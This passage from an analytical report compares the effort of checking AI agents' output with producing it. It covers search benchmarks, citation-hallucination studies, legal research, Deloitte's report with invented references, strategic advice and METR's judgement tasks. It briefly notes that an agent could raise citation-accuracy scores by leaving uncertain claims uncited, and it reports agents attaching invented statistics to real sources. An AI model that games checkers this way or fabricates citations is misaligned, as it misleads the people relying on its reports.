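For GLM-4.5 on BrowseComp, checking an answer took 0.24 times as many calls as finding one. This figure counts an agent's searches rather than a person's time, so it isn't quite the check-to-do ratio. It probably also understates how much more work finding takes than checking, because GLM-4.5 answered only 19% to 27% of the questions correctly in a single attempt, so most of its 75-call searches ended in a wrong answer.

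Zeng and colleagues then compared two ways of using extra computing power. When GLM-4.5 searched eight times for each answer and took the most common result, it was right 35.7% of the time. Searching 32 times raised accuracy to 40.8% and took about 560 more tool calls. Adding a checker to the original eight searches raised accuracy to 45% and took about 100 more calls than the eight searches alone. Each percentage point gained therefore took about 110 extra calls with more searching and about 11 with a checker.

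The checker still made many mistakes. For 67% of the questions, at least one of GLM-4.5's 32 searches found the right answer, but the best combination of searching and checking got only 54% right. A checker may fail to find the page that confirms a clue, or accept weak evidence for a wrong answer. If two games fitted every clue, checking would not show which one the questioner meant. Newer models probably score much higher, but the asymmetry comes mostly from the way the questions are built, so it should remain.

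Some short answers don't have this advantage. On the xbench-DeepSearch benchmark, the checker raised GLM-4.5's accuracy only from 67.6% to 68.0%. One question asks how much text, measured in tokens, OpenAI's codex-1 agent could handle at once in May 2025. The answer is 192,000, but knowing the number doesn't help anyone find the page that confirms it. Unlike the BrowseComp question, which supplies several facts to test, this one leaves only the answer itself to test. The agent could make checking much easier by returning a link to the page where it found the number, which would serve as a certificate that takes seconds to check.

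### Whether the sources exist and support the claims

Now suppose a manager asks an agent for a report on the four-day week and receives one with 100 factual claims, most of them with citations. Before relying on it, the manager needs to know four things:

1. Does each source exist?
2. Does it support the claim?
3. Did the agent choose and weigh the evidence fairly?
4. Is anything important missing?

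The manager can go through the claims one at a time, checking that each cited source exists and supports the claim. This work grows with the number of claims, and software can do part of it. Whether the report is fair and complete depends on evidence that it may not include.

Invented citations have embarrassed lawyers and consultants, but they are the easiest of these problems to catch. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses cited by ten AI models and research agents from 2025. Between 5% and 18% of the addresses didn't load, depending on the system. For 3% to 13% of all the addresses, the Wayback Machine, a huge archive of old web pages, had no copy either. Those pages probably never existed, though a few may have been real pages that nobody archived.

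Rao and colleagues then gave three models a short program that opens each link and looks for an archived copy. The models used it to correct their own citations, and the share of dead links fell below 1% for all three. For GPT-5.1, it fell from 16% to 0.6%. The program couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links, largely because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors, but about 89% of a sample of these were accessible. With such a program, checking that a cited page exists takes almost no work, but the check doesn't show whether the page is relevant to the claim.

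Someone or something has to read a cited page to find out whether it supports the claim. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to check reports from three of the highest-ranked open-source research agents. Of the sentences that needed a citation, the cited sources supported 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model.

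An unsupported sentence may still be true. In AI-Q's reports, about 31% of the errors were claims that went beyond the agent's own material. The rest were citation faults, such as a missing link to a source that did support the claim. TrajectoryKit's errors were more serious, because about 95% were claims that went beyond its material, and it repeatedly attached an invented statistic to a real source.

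Other measurements are more favourable. *MemoNoveltyAgent* (2026) evaluates reports on whether research papers are original. It gives a citation accuracy of 87.6% for a GPT-5 research agent and 89.9% for its own system, or 93.7% after that system checked and revised its draft. But this measure covers only claims with a citation. According to *DEER* (2025), automatic citation checkers typically skip sentences without one, so an agent could improve its score by leaving its least certain claims uncited.

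AI-Q made most of its mistakes when combining sources. Only 3.8% of its extracts, each copied from a single page, were faulty, but 70.8% of the sentences in its research notes, which draw on several pages, had a mistake. Hirsch and colleagues gave the extracts instead of the notes to the part of AI-Q that writes the final report. On a larger set of questions, the share of supported sentences rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, with no noticeable loss of quality.

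### What it costs to check 100 claims

If the manager spends five minutes on each claim, checking 100 claims takes eight hours and 20 minutes, not including any search for omissions. The agent may have written the report in far less time. One GPT research agent took about 18 minutes on average, according to *MemoNoveltyAgent*.

Checking a claim may take more than five minutes. The people who checked a sample of AI-Q's sentences for Hirsch and colleagues took about ten minutes per sentence, even though they already had the agent's material and didn't have to open web pages. They had to sort errors into types, which a manager could skip. But at ten minutes each, 100 claims would take almost 17 hours to check.

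Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, set a higher standard by checking whether each claim agreed with the published research as a whole, because a cited paper can be outdated or disputed. Reaching verdicts on 944 claims took experts more than 400 hours over four rounds. On the main test set, the first round accounted for about two-thirds of the work. If that share holds for all the claims, the first round took about 17 minutes per claim. They chose many of the claims for being important or risky, so ordinary ones would probably be quicker to check.

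Even at that pace, the experts, who were PhD students checking reports on questions from their own specialities, missed many errors. Huang and colleagues had hidden 143 claims with known answers among the others, and the students judged only 87 of these (60.8%) correctly. The researchers had deliberately introduced an error into 120 of the 143, so a student who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The students caught between 64 and 87 of the 120 errors (53% to 73%), depending on how many of the 23 sound claims they judged correctly. Accuracy rose to 90.9% after three further rounds in which the students reviewed the arguments of AI fact-checkers.

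The manager could save time by checking a random sample. Among the claims that the researchers hadn't altered, 27% were unsupported. At that rate, a sample of 20 claims would almost certainly include some errors. But if only three of the 100 claims are wrong, there is about an even chance that the sample contains none of them. Sampling can therefore expose a careless report, but it is likely to miss a single wrong figure on which a decision depends. It makes more sense to start with the claims that would change the conclusion if they were false.

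### Whether the evidence is fair and complete

A report can mislead even if every claim in it is true. Suppose that of ten good trials of the four-day week, six found a rise in productivity and four found no change. A report that describes only the six could pass every check on its citations and still leave the manager far too optimistic.

An agent can make a selection like this without intending to mislead. If the first documents it reads support a claim, it may search for similar ones and stop before it finds the evidence against the claim. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a publicly available research agent and 36 tasks, each with a fixed set of documents for and against a claim. The researchers changed only the order of the search results, putting either the supporting or the opposing documents first. By the fourth search, the two runs in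 a pair were using different queries in 64% of pairs and had selected a different series of documents in 75%.

Xiao and colleagues scored each document from −1 for one side to 1 for the other. After the agent had read two documents, their average score differed by 0.58 depending on the order of the documents. In about half the runs, that average favored a different side from the full set. On questions from medical reviews, where other models made four searches, the difference was 0.24. These numbers are probably too high for a full research report, because an agent that reads hundreds of documents should depend less on the first few.

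The same researchers devised a statistical correction that reduced the error in the two-document test by 60%. It requires a complete list of the available documents and the probability that the agent would pick each one, and a manager with a finished report has neither. So someone has to search for the available evidence and decide how much weight a large trial deserves compared with a company's survey of its own staff.

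Omissions are just as hard to check, because fact-checking only tests what a report says. To measure omissions in *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a hidden list of about 300 related facts for each of 144 research questions by following links from a Wikipedia article. An AI judge then marked which of these facts each agent's report covered. Of the 16 agents, Claude Opus 5 had the highest coverage score at 57%, followed by Grok 4.5 at 51%. The score combines breadth and depth, so it isn't simply the percentage of facts that a report mentions.

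A score of 57% doesn't mean that Claude's reports were bad. The agents saw only the question, and a sensible report would leave out many of the 300 facts. Whether an omission matters depends on what the reader needs the report for, which can't be determined from a list of facts from Wikipedia. The hidden list works like the answer key to a maths competition. A manager with a new question doesn't have such a list and would have to research the topic to make one.

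A second search can give a rough estimate of how much the agent's report has missed. If a colleague finds ten relevant studies in two hours, and eight of them are in the report, the report probably has about 80% of the studies that such a search can find. This works badly if the colleague uses the same search engine and search terms as the agent, since both will then miss the same studies.

Someone who knows the field well can check for omissions much faster, because they will notice at once if a famous trial is missing, so their check-to-do ratio may be quite low. But the people with the most reason to order a report on the four-day week don't know the research, and to check for omissions they would have to pay an expert or do a lot of reading.

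### Kosmos and the reliability of synthesis

A research report is usually valuable because it draws the evidence together, but agents may be least reliable at this. Kosmos is a research agent that Edison Scientific introduced in November 2025. It takes a dataset and a research objective, spends up to 12 hours analysing the data and reading papers, and then writes three or four reports. Every statement in them cites a paper or the code behind an analysis.

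Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three of these reports and asked independent scientists to judge them. The scientists couldn't see the cited papers or code. They had to reproduce each result with their own analysis or look for support in the literature, so they were testing whether the statement was right and not just whether its source backed it up. Here is what they found:

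| Type of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Literature | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 57.9% |
| All statements | 79.4% |

The percentages imply that there were only 19 synthesis statements, and 11 of them were accurate. With so few, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Synthesis was still probably less reliable than the other two types.

A conclusion often depends on several statements. With an overall accuracy of 79.4%, if a conclusion needs five statements to be true and errors are independent, there is about a 32% chance that all five are. A scientist who wants to act on the conclusion therefore has to check each of them. The evaluation also didn't cover anything that Kosmos had left out.

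These figures come from a year-old system, and the underlying models have improved a great deal since then. Newer evaluations don't show whether the weakness in synthesis remains, because they measure different things. Hirsch and colleagues checked whether sources support individual sentences, and DRBench Pro measures how much of a topic a report covers.

### Are the tasks most worth delegating the hardest to check?

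In "vibe researching", a scientist describes what they want in ordinary language, and AI agents search the literature, write the code, analyse the data and draft the paper. The name comes from "vibe coding", in which people have AI write software without reading the code closely. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, April 2026) argues that the tasks most worth handing to agents are also the hardest to check.

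Feng and Liu think reviewing a 200-line script takes more concentrated effort than writing it. The writer understands the script by the time it is finished, but a reviewer has to work out the writer's logic before judging whether the script is correct. Longer work with more steps of reasoning gives the reviewer more to reconstruct. Similarly, judging whether a statistical analysis suits the data takes the same knowledge as choosing the analysis. They conclude that the researcher does nearly as much thinking as before, but now to inspect the work instead of producing it. Under deadline pressure, the researcher may start to skim.

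Feng and Liu wrote a perspective article and didn't measure the effort they discuss. Taken as a general rule, their argument conflicts with the search results, where checking an answer took fewer tool calls than finding one and the gap was wider on harder searches. GLM-4.5 needed about 17 calls to find an answer on GAIA and 11 to check one. On BrowseComp it needed 75 calls to find an answer and 18 to check one, and on the Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp it needed 48 and nine.

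The argument fails here because the checker doesn't need to reconstruct the agent's reasoning. Whether a game fits the clues doesn't depend on how many other games the agent tried first. A harder question gives the agent more places to look, but it may have no more clues to check. Similarly, Lean's kernel could check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without retracing Claude's search for it.

Feng and Liu's argument fits better when a task is hard because it involves many judgements. An average Kosmos run reads 1,500 papers, which would take a person 375 hours at the 15 minutes per paper that Mitchener and colleagues assume. If the final reports cite 60 of those papers, reading the cited ones takes 15 hours, or 4% as long. The more papers an agent reads and discards, the less time it takes to check its citations relative to doing the work. But a reviewer who wants to know whether the agent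 was right to discard the other 1,440 papers would need another 360 hours to read them.

Much also depends on what makes a task "worth delegating". If it means that the task takes a person a long time, difficult searches are a clear counterexample. If it means that the agent saves a lot of time overall, the time spent checking is already counted, so a task that takes as long to check as to do isn't worth delegating.

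The manager who wants to know about the four-day week could therefore ask the agent to find every trial that had a control group and at least 500 employees, and to quote the passage that gives the result, instead of asking for a verdict. The manager could confirm in a few minutes that a listed trial meets these conditions. Weighing the trials personally would take longer than reading the agent's verdict, but the manager would not have to work out how the agent reached it. The list could still be missing a trial, and the manager could only find out by searching again.

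## Legal research and consulting reports

A manager who orders a report on the four-day week can decide how thoroughly to check it. Lawyers have less choice because they have professional duties to be honest and not to mislead the court, and they are responsible for whatever they file. Joshua Yuvaraj argued in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (October 2025) that these duties cancel much of the benefit of AI in legal practice.

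### The verification-value paradox

Yuvaraj, who teaches law at the University of Auckland, defines the net value of AI to a lawyer as the efficiency gain minus the cost of checking the output by hand. In time alone, and before anyone redoes bad work, this is H − M − R. The argument that the result will often be close to zero has six premises:

1. A generative AI model reproduces patterns from its training data and has no built-in link to the facts, so any of its output may be false.
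2. Users can't see how the model reached an answer, so they can't judge the answer by its reasoning.
3. Neither flaw will disappear soon.
4. Lawyers must stand by the accuracy of everything they produce, so they have to check all of the output.
5. The more important the output, the more important it is to check.
6. Automated checking tools may have the same two flaws, so they don't remove the need for manual checks.

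In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, Yuvaraj concludes that any gain in efficiency in research, drafting and document review will bring a correspondingly greater need for checking, but calls this a hypothesis. The article cites a study in which AI tools made for law firms produced false information between 17% and 33% of the time. These error rates are a good reason to check, but they don't show how long checking takes.

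The fifth premise is weaker than it looks. High stakes call for more checking, but a lawyer preparing a murder appeal would also research it more carefully without AI. If the stakes add to the work of doing the research as well as the work of checking it, the saving from AI needn't shrink. Yuvaraj's argument does gain support from the fact that a lawyer who found a case by reading it already knows that it exists and roughly what it decided, while a lawyer who receives it from an AI model has to establish both.

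Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* illustrates the paradox with an example in which an AI model does legal research that would take a lawyer ten hours, and returns 25 citations. The lawyer then has to confirm that each case exists and supports the point, which could take eight hours or more. Nobody measured these numbers, but even if they are right, the lawyer saves up to two hours, which many firms would be glad to have.

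### The reply from practice

Slaw published a practitioner's reply, *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, in November 2025. It mainly objects that Yuvaraj collected no new data on how long lawyers take to check AI output, or on whether cases found by AI take longer to check than cases found in other ways. It also objects to treating legal work as one task, because a firm that finds AI useless for legal research can still use it for other parts of a file.

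The reply adds that lawyers have always checked junior colleagues' memos and expert reports, that editing a mediocre first draft is faster than starting from a blank page, and that many litigators cite cases they haven't read. It offers little data of its own to support these claims. It also says that Yuvaraj's only example of an unreliable legal tool is one South African start-up. A commenter on the article responded with a passage in which Yuvaraj also calls the AI tools of Westlaw and Lexis, the big legal databases, unreliable.

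The same reader made a better point, that someone looking for an invented case will never find it and may take a long time to be sure it doesn't exist. A citation in a textbook doesn't cause this problem.

### Three kinds of legal work

A lawyer might ask an agent to draft an email to a client about moving a meeting. The lawyer knows the facts, can read the draft in half a minute, and loses little if the wording is clumsy. Yuvaraj's argument hardly applies here, although the agent doesn't save much time either.

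Confirming that a cited case exists is also quick if the case is real and the lawyer has a good database, but it is risky to skip. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 drafting requests to eight successive default models from the free version of ChatGPT. They counted a citation as invented if the case didn't exist or the reference belonged to a different case. The rate of invented citations fell from around 25% for early models to 1.23% for a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If errors are independent, a brief with 25 citations has a 27% chance of containing at least one invented citation at the lowest rate, and an 82% chance at GPT-5.1's rate.

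Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which are harder to look up. So, as Yuvaraj predicts, part of the work of checking can grow even as the models improve.

How long it takes to check whether a case exists depends on the database. In Canada, the free service CanLII has nearly every judgment since 2001, and a Canadian tribunal said that checking takes only "a simple search on CanLII". The United States has no free equivalent. Liu and colleagues found that 132 correct citations in their test set were missing from CourtListener, the main free collection they used. An AI checker built on Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of these as invented, while one built on GPT-5 flagged 25%. Commercial databases cover more, but their providers can charge up to $100 per search. An American without a subscription may therefore be unable to tell whether a citation is invented,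 even when a Canadian could check it in seconds.

These checkers also test the sixth premise. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and added some false case summaries written by AI. The GPT-5 agent caught 84% of the errors, including 95% of altered quotations but only 53% of wrong page numbers. About three in five of the passages it flagged contained no planted error. Claude Opus 4.8, working in Anthropic's Claude Code, raised far fewer false alarms but caught only 63% of the errors. Such tools reduce the burden of checking, because a lawyer can quickly confirm an altered quotation once a tool has flagged it. But Yuvaraj is right that they don't remove the burden, since a lawyer can't assume that an unflagged citation is sound.

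Judging whether the cited cases support an argument takes much longer. Suppose an agent cites five cases to show that a landlord must pay for a tenant's hotel during repairs. The lawyer has to read them, find out whether later courts overruled any, and consider whether the facts are close enough to the client's. The lawyer also needs to know which cases the landlord's side will cite, and checking the agent's citations won't show whether it left those out.

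There may also be no single right answer to check against. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which proposes computer-checked legal reasoning modelled on mathematics, acknowledges that legal questions often have competing interpretations, whereas most mathematical statements can be proved or disproved. A computer could confirm that a conclusion follows from one reading of a statute, but a judge might prefer another.

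Experienced lawyers can spot some of these problems quickly. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a test in which defenders put 100 queries to NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies. They found issues in 66% of the answers, including some that missed finer points of the legal context. An answer with an issue can still be useful, and current tools are probably better. But a junior lawyer or a defendant without a lawyer would presumably have noticed fewer of the problems.

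### Measured time savings

Some measurements now bear on both Yuvaraj's hypothesis and the reply. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment by Schwarcz and colleagues in which students did six realistic legal tasks with one of two AI tools or without AI. The tools reduced the time taken by 12% to 37%, depending on the task and tool. The students had no client or judge to answer to, so they may have checked less than a practising lawyer would.

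Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) measured speed and accuracy in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who didn't respond to a lawsuit. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County gets up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt collection cases. Its attorneys spend an average of about four minutes on each request, although a file is about 55 pages long. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted the judgment. They found that the court should have refused the judgment in 4% of them because of serious defects, and should have awarded less in another 10%. In 32%, the debt collector should have corrected errors before the court granted the judgment.

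The researchers built an assistant that assesses each case against seven legal requirements, such as whether the debt is recent enough to sue over. For each recommendation, it highlights the relevant quotation or table in the original file. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those who used the assistant were 25.9% faster on the average requirement and 6.0% more accurate. The benefits were greatest for requirements that involve a lot of searching, where they took up to 34% less time and made up to 62% fewer errors.

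Even with the evidence highlighted, checking the assistant's recommendation took about 74% as long as reviewing the requirement unaided. That ratio is much higher than the 0.27 from GDPval, which gives Yuvaraj some support. But saving about a quarter of the time still matters, particularly when the decisions also become more accurate. The audit also supports the reply's point that human lawyers make mistakes, so a fair comparison can't assume work done without AI is correct.

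This task suits an assistant unusually well because the requirements are fixed and all the evidence is in the file. A lawyer looking for a client's best argument doesn't have a list of seven things to confirm.

Worledge and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students read legal complaints. When AI highlighted the important passages, the students finished 30% faster with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Highlights probably helped more because they lead readers to the original words, whereas a careful reader of a summary still has to find them.

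The Scottish solicitor Brian Inkster has described spending roughly two hours checking for every hour AI saves, according to Webber Wentzel's *The Legal AI Race to the Bottom*. This is one lawyer's impression, though it may well be accurate for research with a tool that invents cases. The controlled studies are better evidence, but they used narrower tasks. Together, they suggest that AI saves between a tenth and a third of the time spent on well-defined legal work, but they don't establish whether it saves any time on research for a difficult case.

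### Who has to check, and what it costs not to

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) explains that the American Bar Association's Opinion 512 lets a lawyer check less of a tool's output when earlier tests give a reasonable basis for relying on it. This weakens Yuvaraj's fourth premise, but few lawyers have run such tests, and developers may change a model without changing its name. The tests would also have to be large. If a lawyer checks 50 citations and finds that all are real, the tool could still be inventing up to about 6% of its citations. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 citations without an error.

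Courts still hold the people who file documents responsible for them. Lawyers Weekly reports that in April 2026 the Federal Court of Australia issued a practice note confirming that users remain responsible for AI-assisted material and may have to explain which tool they used and how. New York's model rule for court filings requires careful review where a judge has adopted it. *From Process to Evidence* points out that a lawyer's certificate shows only that a review took place. Whether the review would have caught an error depends on where the tool tends to fail, which the lawyer usually doesn't know.

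Lawyers have told courts that they had no time to check the AI's work. Liu and colleagues cite *Lexos Media IP v. Overstock.com*, a February 2026 order from the federal court in Kansas, as one of several cases in which this explanation came up. Lack of time is a weak excuse for citing an invented case, since looking up a citation takes far less time than the research the AI replaced. A lawyer who had no time to read 25 judgments has a more serious problem, because having to read them reduces the time that AI saves.

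The penalties can far outweigh the time saved. Lawyers Weekly reports that in 2025 the regulator in the Australian state of Victoria changed the terms of a lawyer's practising certificate after inaccurate AI-generated citations and summaries reached a court. American courts have increased their sanctions because lighter ones didn't stop such filings. Yet Liu and colleagues identified more than 1,000 filings with invented citations, and the number is growing each year.

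If a lawyer doesn't check a brief, the opposing lawyers, the court's clerks and the judge have to do it. The lawyer's saving then looks large because other people are doing the checking. Easier drafting may also increase the number of filings. Worledge and colleagues expect that debt buyers may use AI to bring more cases, which would leave even less time per case in a court that already spends four minutes on each.

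### The Deloitte report

Consultants don't usually have an opponent who looks up their sources. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the system that penalises people on unemployment benefits who don't meet their obligations. The department wanted to know whether the system was working as intended. Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025, and the department published it.

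Three days before the report was due to be delivered, a staff member at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations sent Deloitte a list of problems with the references. The list, which the department later released, contained broken links and misplaced page numbers. The report also cited books and articles that didn't exist, but those references had no links to test.

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed the errors and alerted the media, according to Fortune (2025). On 22 August, a journalist sent the department a list of errors. The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. It also cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title and used the article to support a design recommendation, although the article argues against overly restrictive conditions on benefits.

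A second query, five days later, concerned a quotation that the report attributed to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a federal court order. The order had no such paragraphs and did not contain the quotation. The report also misspelled the judge's name and gave the case number of an unrelated migration case.

Deloitte acknowledged that it had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The department had agreed to AI only for analysing computer code. It asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund on the report, which had cost about US$290,000. Deloitte (2025) apologised in October and accepted that staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes". Deloitte had already told the department that the corrections didn't affect the findings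 or recommendations.

An outsider could easily check all these errors. Crawford could say at once whether she had written a book, and anyone could open the court order and count the paragraphs. The Carney error took slightly more effort, because someone had to know or read the article. But the report also relied on interviews and internal documents that Deloitte held on file. When the department checked each reference, it marked several of these as accurate and noted that they weren't publicly available. An outsider couldn't have discovered whether Deloitte had misread an interview.

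The department's table recorded whether each reference matched a real document, but not whether the document supported the sentence that cited it. For an invented article attributed to Carolyn Adams, the table listed Deloitte's replacement, a real article about the structure of the Australian information commissioner's office. That article would pass a check for existence even if it did not support the sentence.

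The number of exposed errors is therefore a poor measure of the quality of the advice. The invented books are good evidence that nobody at Deloitte checked the references properly, and a client could reasonably suspect carelessness elsewhere in the work. But the conclusions about the benefits system could still be sound, as Deloitte maintains, just as a report with perfect footnotes could have reached the wrong ones. The department could have checked the conclusions only by going back to the interviews and the computer code, which is the work it had paid Deloitte to do.

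The 1,000 court filings have the same limitation as evidence. In most of them, a judge or an opponent looked up a citation and found nothing. The count omits briefs that cite only real cases but miss the strongest argument, as well as bad advice that lawyers give clients in private.

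## Strategic advice and the choice of research direction

A client who doubted the Deloitte report's conclusions could have checked them against the interviews and the code. Advice about the future can't be checked this way because the evidence that would settle it doesn't exist yet.

Suppose a company that makes garden tools asks an AI agent whether to start selling in Germany or to develop a cordless hedge trimmer. The agent recommends Germany and the company takes the advice. Three years later the German business makes a profit of €1 million a year.

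The company still doesn't know whether the advice was good. Much of the profit may be due to luck, such as a rival's unforeseeable bankruptcy. If the hedge trimmer would have earned €3 million a year, the company made the wrong choice, but nobody can find out because the company never made the trimmer. Someone with thirty years in the garden tool business will have an opinion but can't settle the question either. If the result is bad three years from now, the company will already have spent the money.

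### How many decisions a track record needs

If nobody can check the advice, a company might check the adviser's record instead. Suppose an adviser picks the better of two options 55% of the time, and a right choice gains €1 million while a wrong one loses €1 million. The advice is worth an average of €100,000 per decision, compared with zero for tossing a coin. But over ten decisions, the coin would do at least as well as the adviser about half the time.

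A fair test needs a pass mark that a coin would rarely reach and the adviser usually would. Statisticians often accept a 5% chance of passing the coin and a 20% chance of failing the adviser. With 620 decisions, a coin is right 310 times on average, and it gets to 331 or more about 5% of the time. The adviser is right 341 times on average and gets to 331 about 80% of the time. With far fewer decisions, luck swamps the difference between them. For an adviser who is right with probability p, the number of decisions is roughly:

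((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p)))/(p − 0.5))²

| How often the adviser is right | Decisions needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 620 |
| 60% | about 160 |
| 70% | about 37 |
| 90% | about 8 |

So a company could recognise a brilliant adviser fairly quickly. But at ten strategic decisions a year, it would take 62 years to confirm that an adviser has a small but valuable edge, and developers usually replace an AI model within months.

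Even 620 is an optimistic estimate, because the calculation assumes that the results of the decisions are independent. If a company opens five shops a year and a recession hits all five, it learns less about its adviser than it would from five independent results. With a correlation of 0.2 between the results in each batch of five, the test needs about 1,100 decisions. The calculation also assumes that somebody can mark each decision right or wrong, which requires knowing what would have happened if the company had chosen the other option.

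An AI agent has one advantage here because thousands of companies can use the same agent. Its developer could collect 620 decisions in a week if the customers agreed to share them. The results would still take years to arrive, and a good record on shop locations might be a poor guide to the agent's advice on mergers. Testing the agent on old decisions would be faster, but the model's training data may include how they turned out.

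Hardly any human consultants can show 620 comparable decisions with known results either, so a company that rejects an agent's advice for lack of a track record should be equally doubtful about a consultant's.

### What a reviewer can still check

Some parts of the advice are quick to check. Suppose the agent estimates in its memo that the German market is worth €400 million a year, and that within three years the company will win 5% of it and keep 5% of those sales as profit, which gives the €1 million. A reviewer can redo the multiplication in a minute and look up the size of the market in perhaps half an hour. If the agent budgets for twelve sales staff on one page and eight on another, a careful reader will notice.

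The recommendation depends mostly on the 5% market share, and none of these checks test it. With a 2% share, the predicted profit would be €400,000, the arithmetic would be just as correct, and the recommendation might be the hedge trimmer. The reviewer could find out how other foreign toolmakers did in Germany. If only three out of ten reached 5%, that figure looks optimistic. This takes longer, though, and the reviewer still has to judge whether the company resembles those three or the other seven.

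Suppose half of such memos recommend the better option (w = 0.5). All the good memos pass the checks on facts and arithmetic, but these checks catch only 20% of the bad ones (d = 0.2), because most bad memos contain errors of judgement and no errors in the facts or arithmetic. By the formula used earlier for software tests, about 56% of the memos that pass are good, so a pass raises the reviewer's confidence from 50% to 56%.

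The checks are still worth doing. If a bad choice costs €1 million and a consultant would charge €20,000 for a new memo, a review that catches one bad memo in every ten memos checked, before anyone acts on it, saves an average of about €98,000 per memo checked. The review itself might cost €1,000 per memo. But passing the checks doesn't show that a memo is sound. Reviewers can forget this more easily when an agent writes fluently and rarely gets a sum wrong, because they are used to spotting weak thinking by the sloppy work that often comes with it.

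### METR's tests of judgement

Choosing a research direction is a similar decision, and researchers have tried to measure how well AI does it. METR's update of 20 November 2026 covers both work that a computer can score and work that requires judgement.

Progress on the first kind of task is very fast. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

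METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the original measurements, which used a suite of more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR paid skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and recorded how long they took. It then ran each AI agent six times on every task and used a curve of success rate against task length to find the agent's time horizon. By May 2026 the suite was too easy for the best models, and METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

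METR chose those tasks to be self-contained, with clear criteria for success that a computer could apply. It says that most jobs aren't like this, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole.

The November update added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the judgement tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

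The models are getting better at designing tests. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models had been "clearly below the bar". The staff still found none of the designs useful, so a model could evidently clear the bar without producing a useful design.

METR's caveats affect both halves of the update. Faisal reports that the human times for the new suite are mostly estimates, so the working-week figure is less reliable than the older measurements. There are also too few judgement tasks to predict how fast models will improve at them. Matt Putz, a co-author, said that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

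Judgement tasks are hard to check partly because the only answer key is other people's judgement. METR's researchers are well placed to say which tests they would use, but another organisation might have liked some of the designs they would not. Philosophical arguments are an even clearer example, because no future event will show who scored them correctly. A model that does worse than people on this task agrees less than they do with the ratings the testers chose as their standard. This probably indicates worse judgement, but it is much weaker evidence of failure than a program crashing.

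METR (2026) had seen something similar in June, in its *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5*. The model solved some difficult software tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Choosing the wrong measure is a serious error for a research agent, because all the later work can go well by that measure and still be useless.

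In the same week as the November update, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on the work its own staff give them than on METR's original tasks. Part of this gap comes from background knowledge, which real assignments rely on and METR deliberately kept out of its tasks, so weak judgement doesn't explain all of it. The gap also fits Wei's verifier's law, since developers can train models most easily on work that a computer can score.

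### Choosing experiments when the results come back

AI has already overtaken experts on a narrower kind of judgement. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Its benchmark gives the researcher the problem and measures only experiment design and interpretation.

TasteVal has eight tasks in AI research, such as choosing the data for training a language model. A person or an AI model acts as the researcher and describes each experiment in words. A separate AI agent, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The researcher then decides what to try next. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, within a limit of 120 hours overall.

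Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the standard. If the expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needed 10, the model counted as twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the computing, while an expert's cost $9,123.

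The interval is wide because there were only eight tasks and results varied enormously between them. The result also depends on comparing the model with the best of about three people on each task, not the best of all 24. But even the bottom of the interval is above 1, and the cost difference is so large that an agent slightly worse than the experts would still have been good value.

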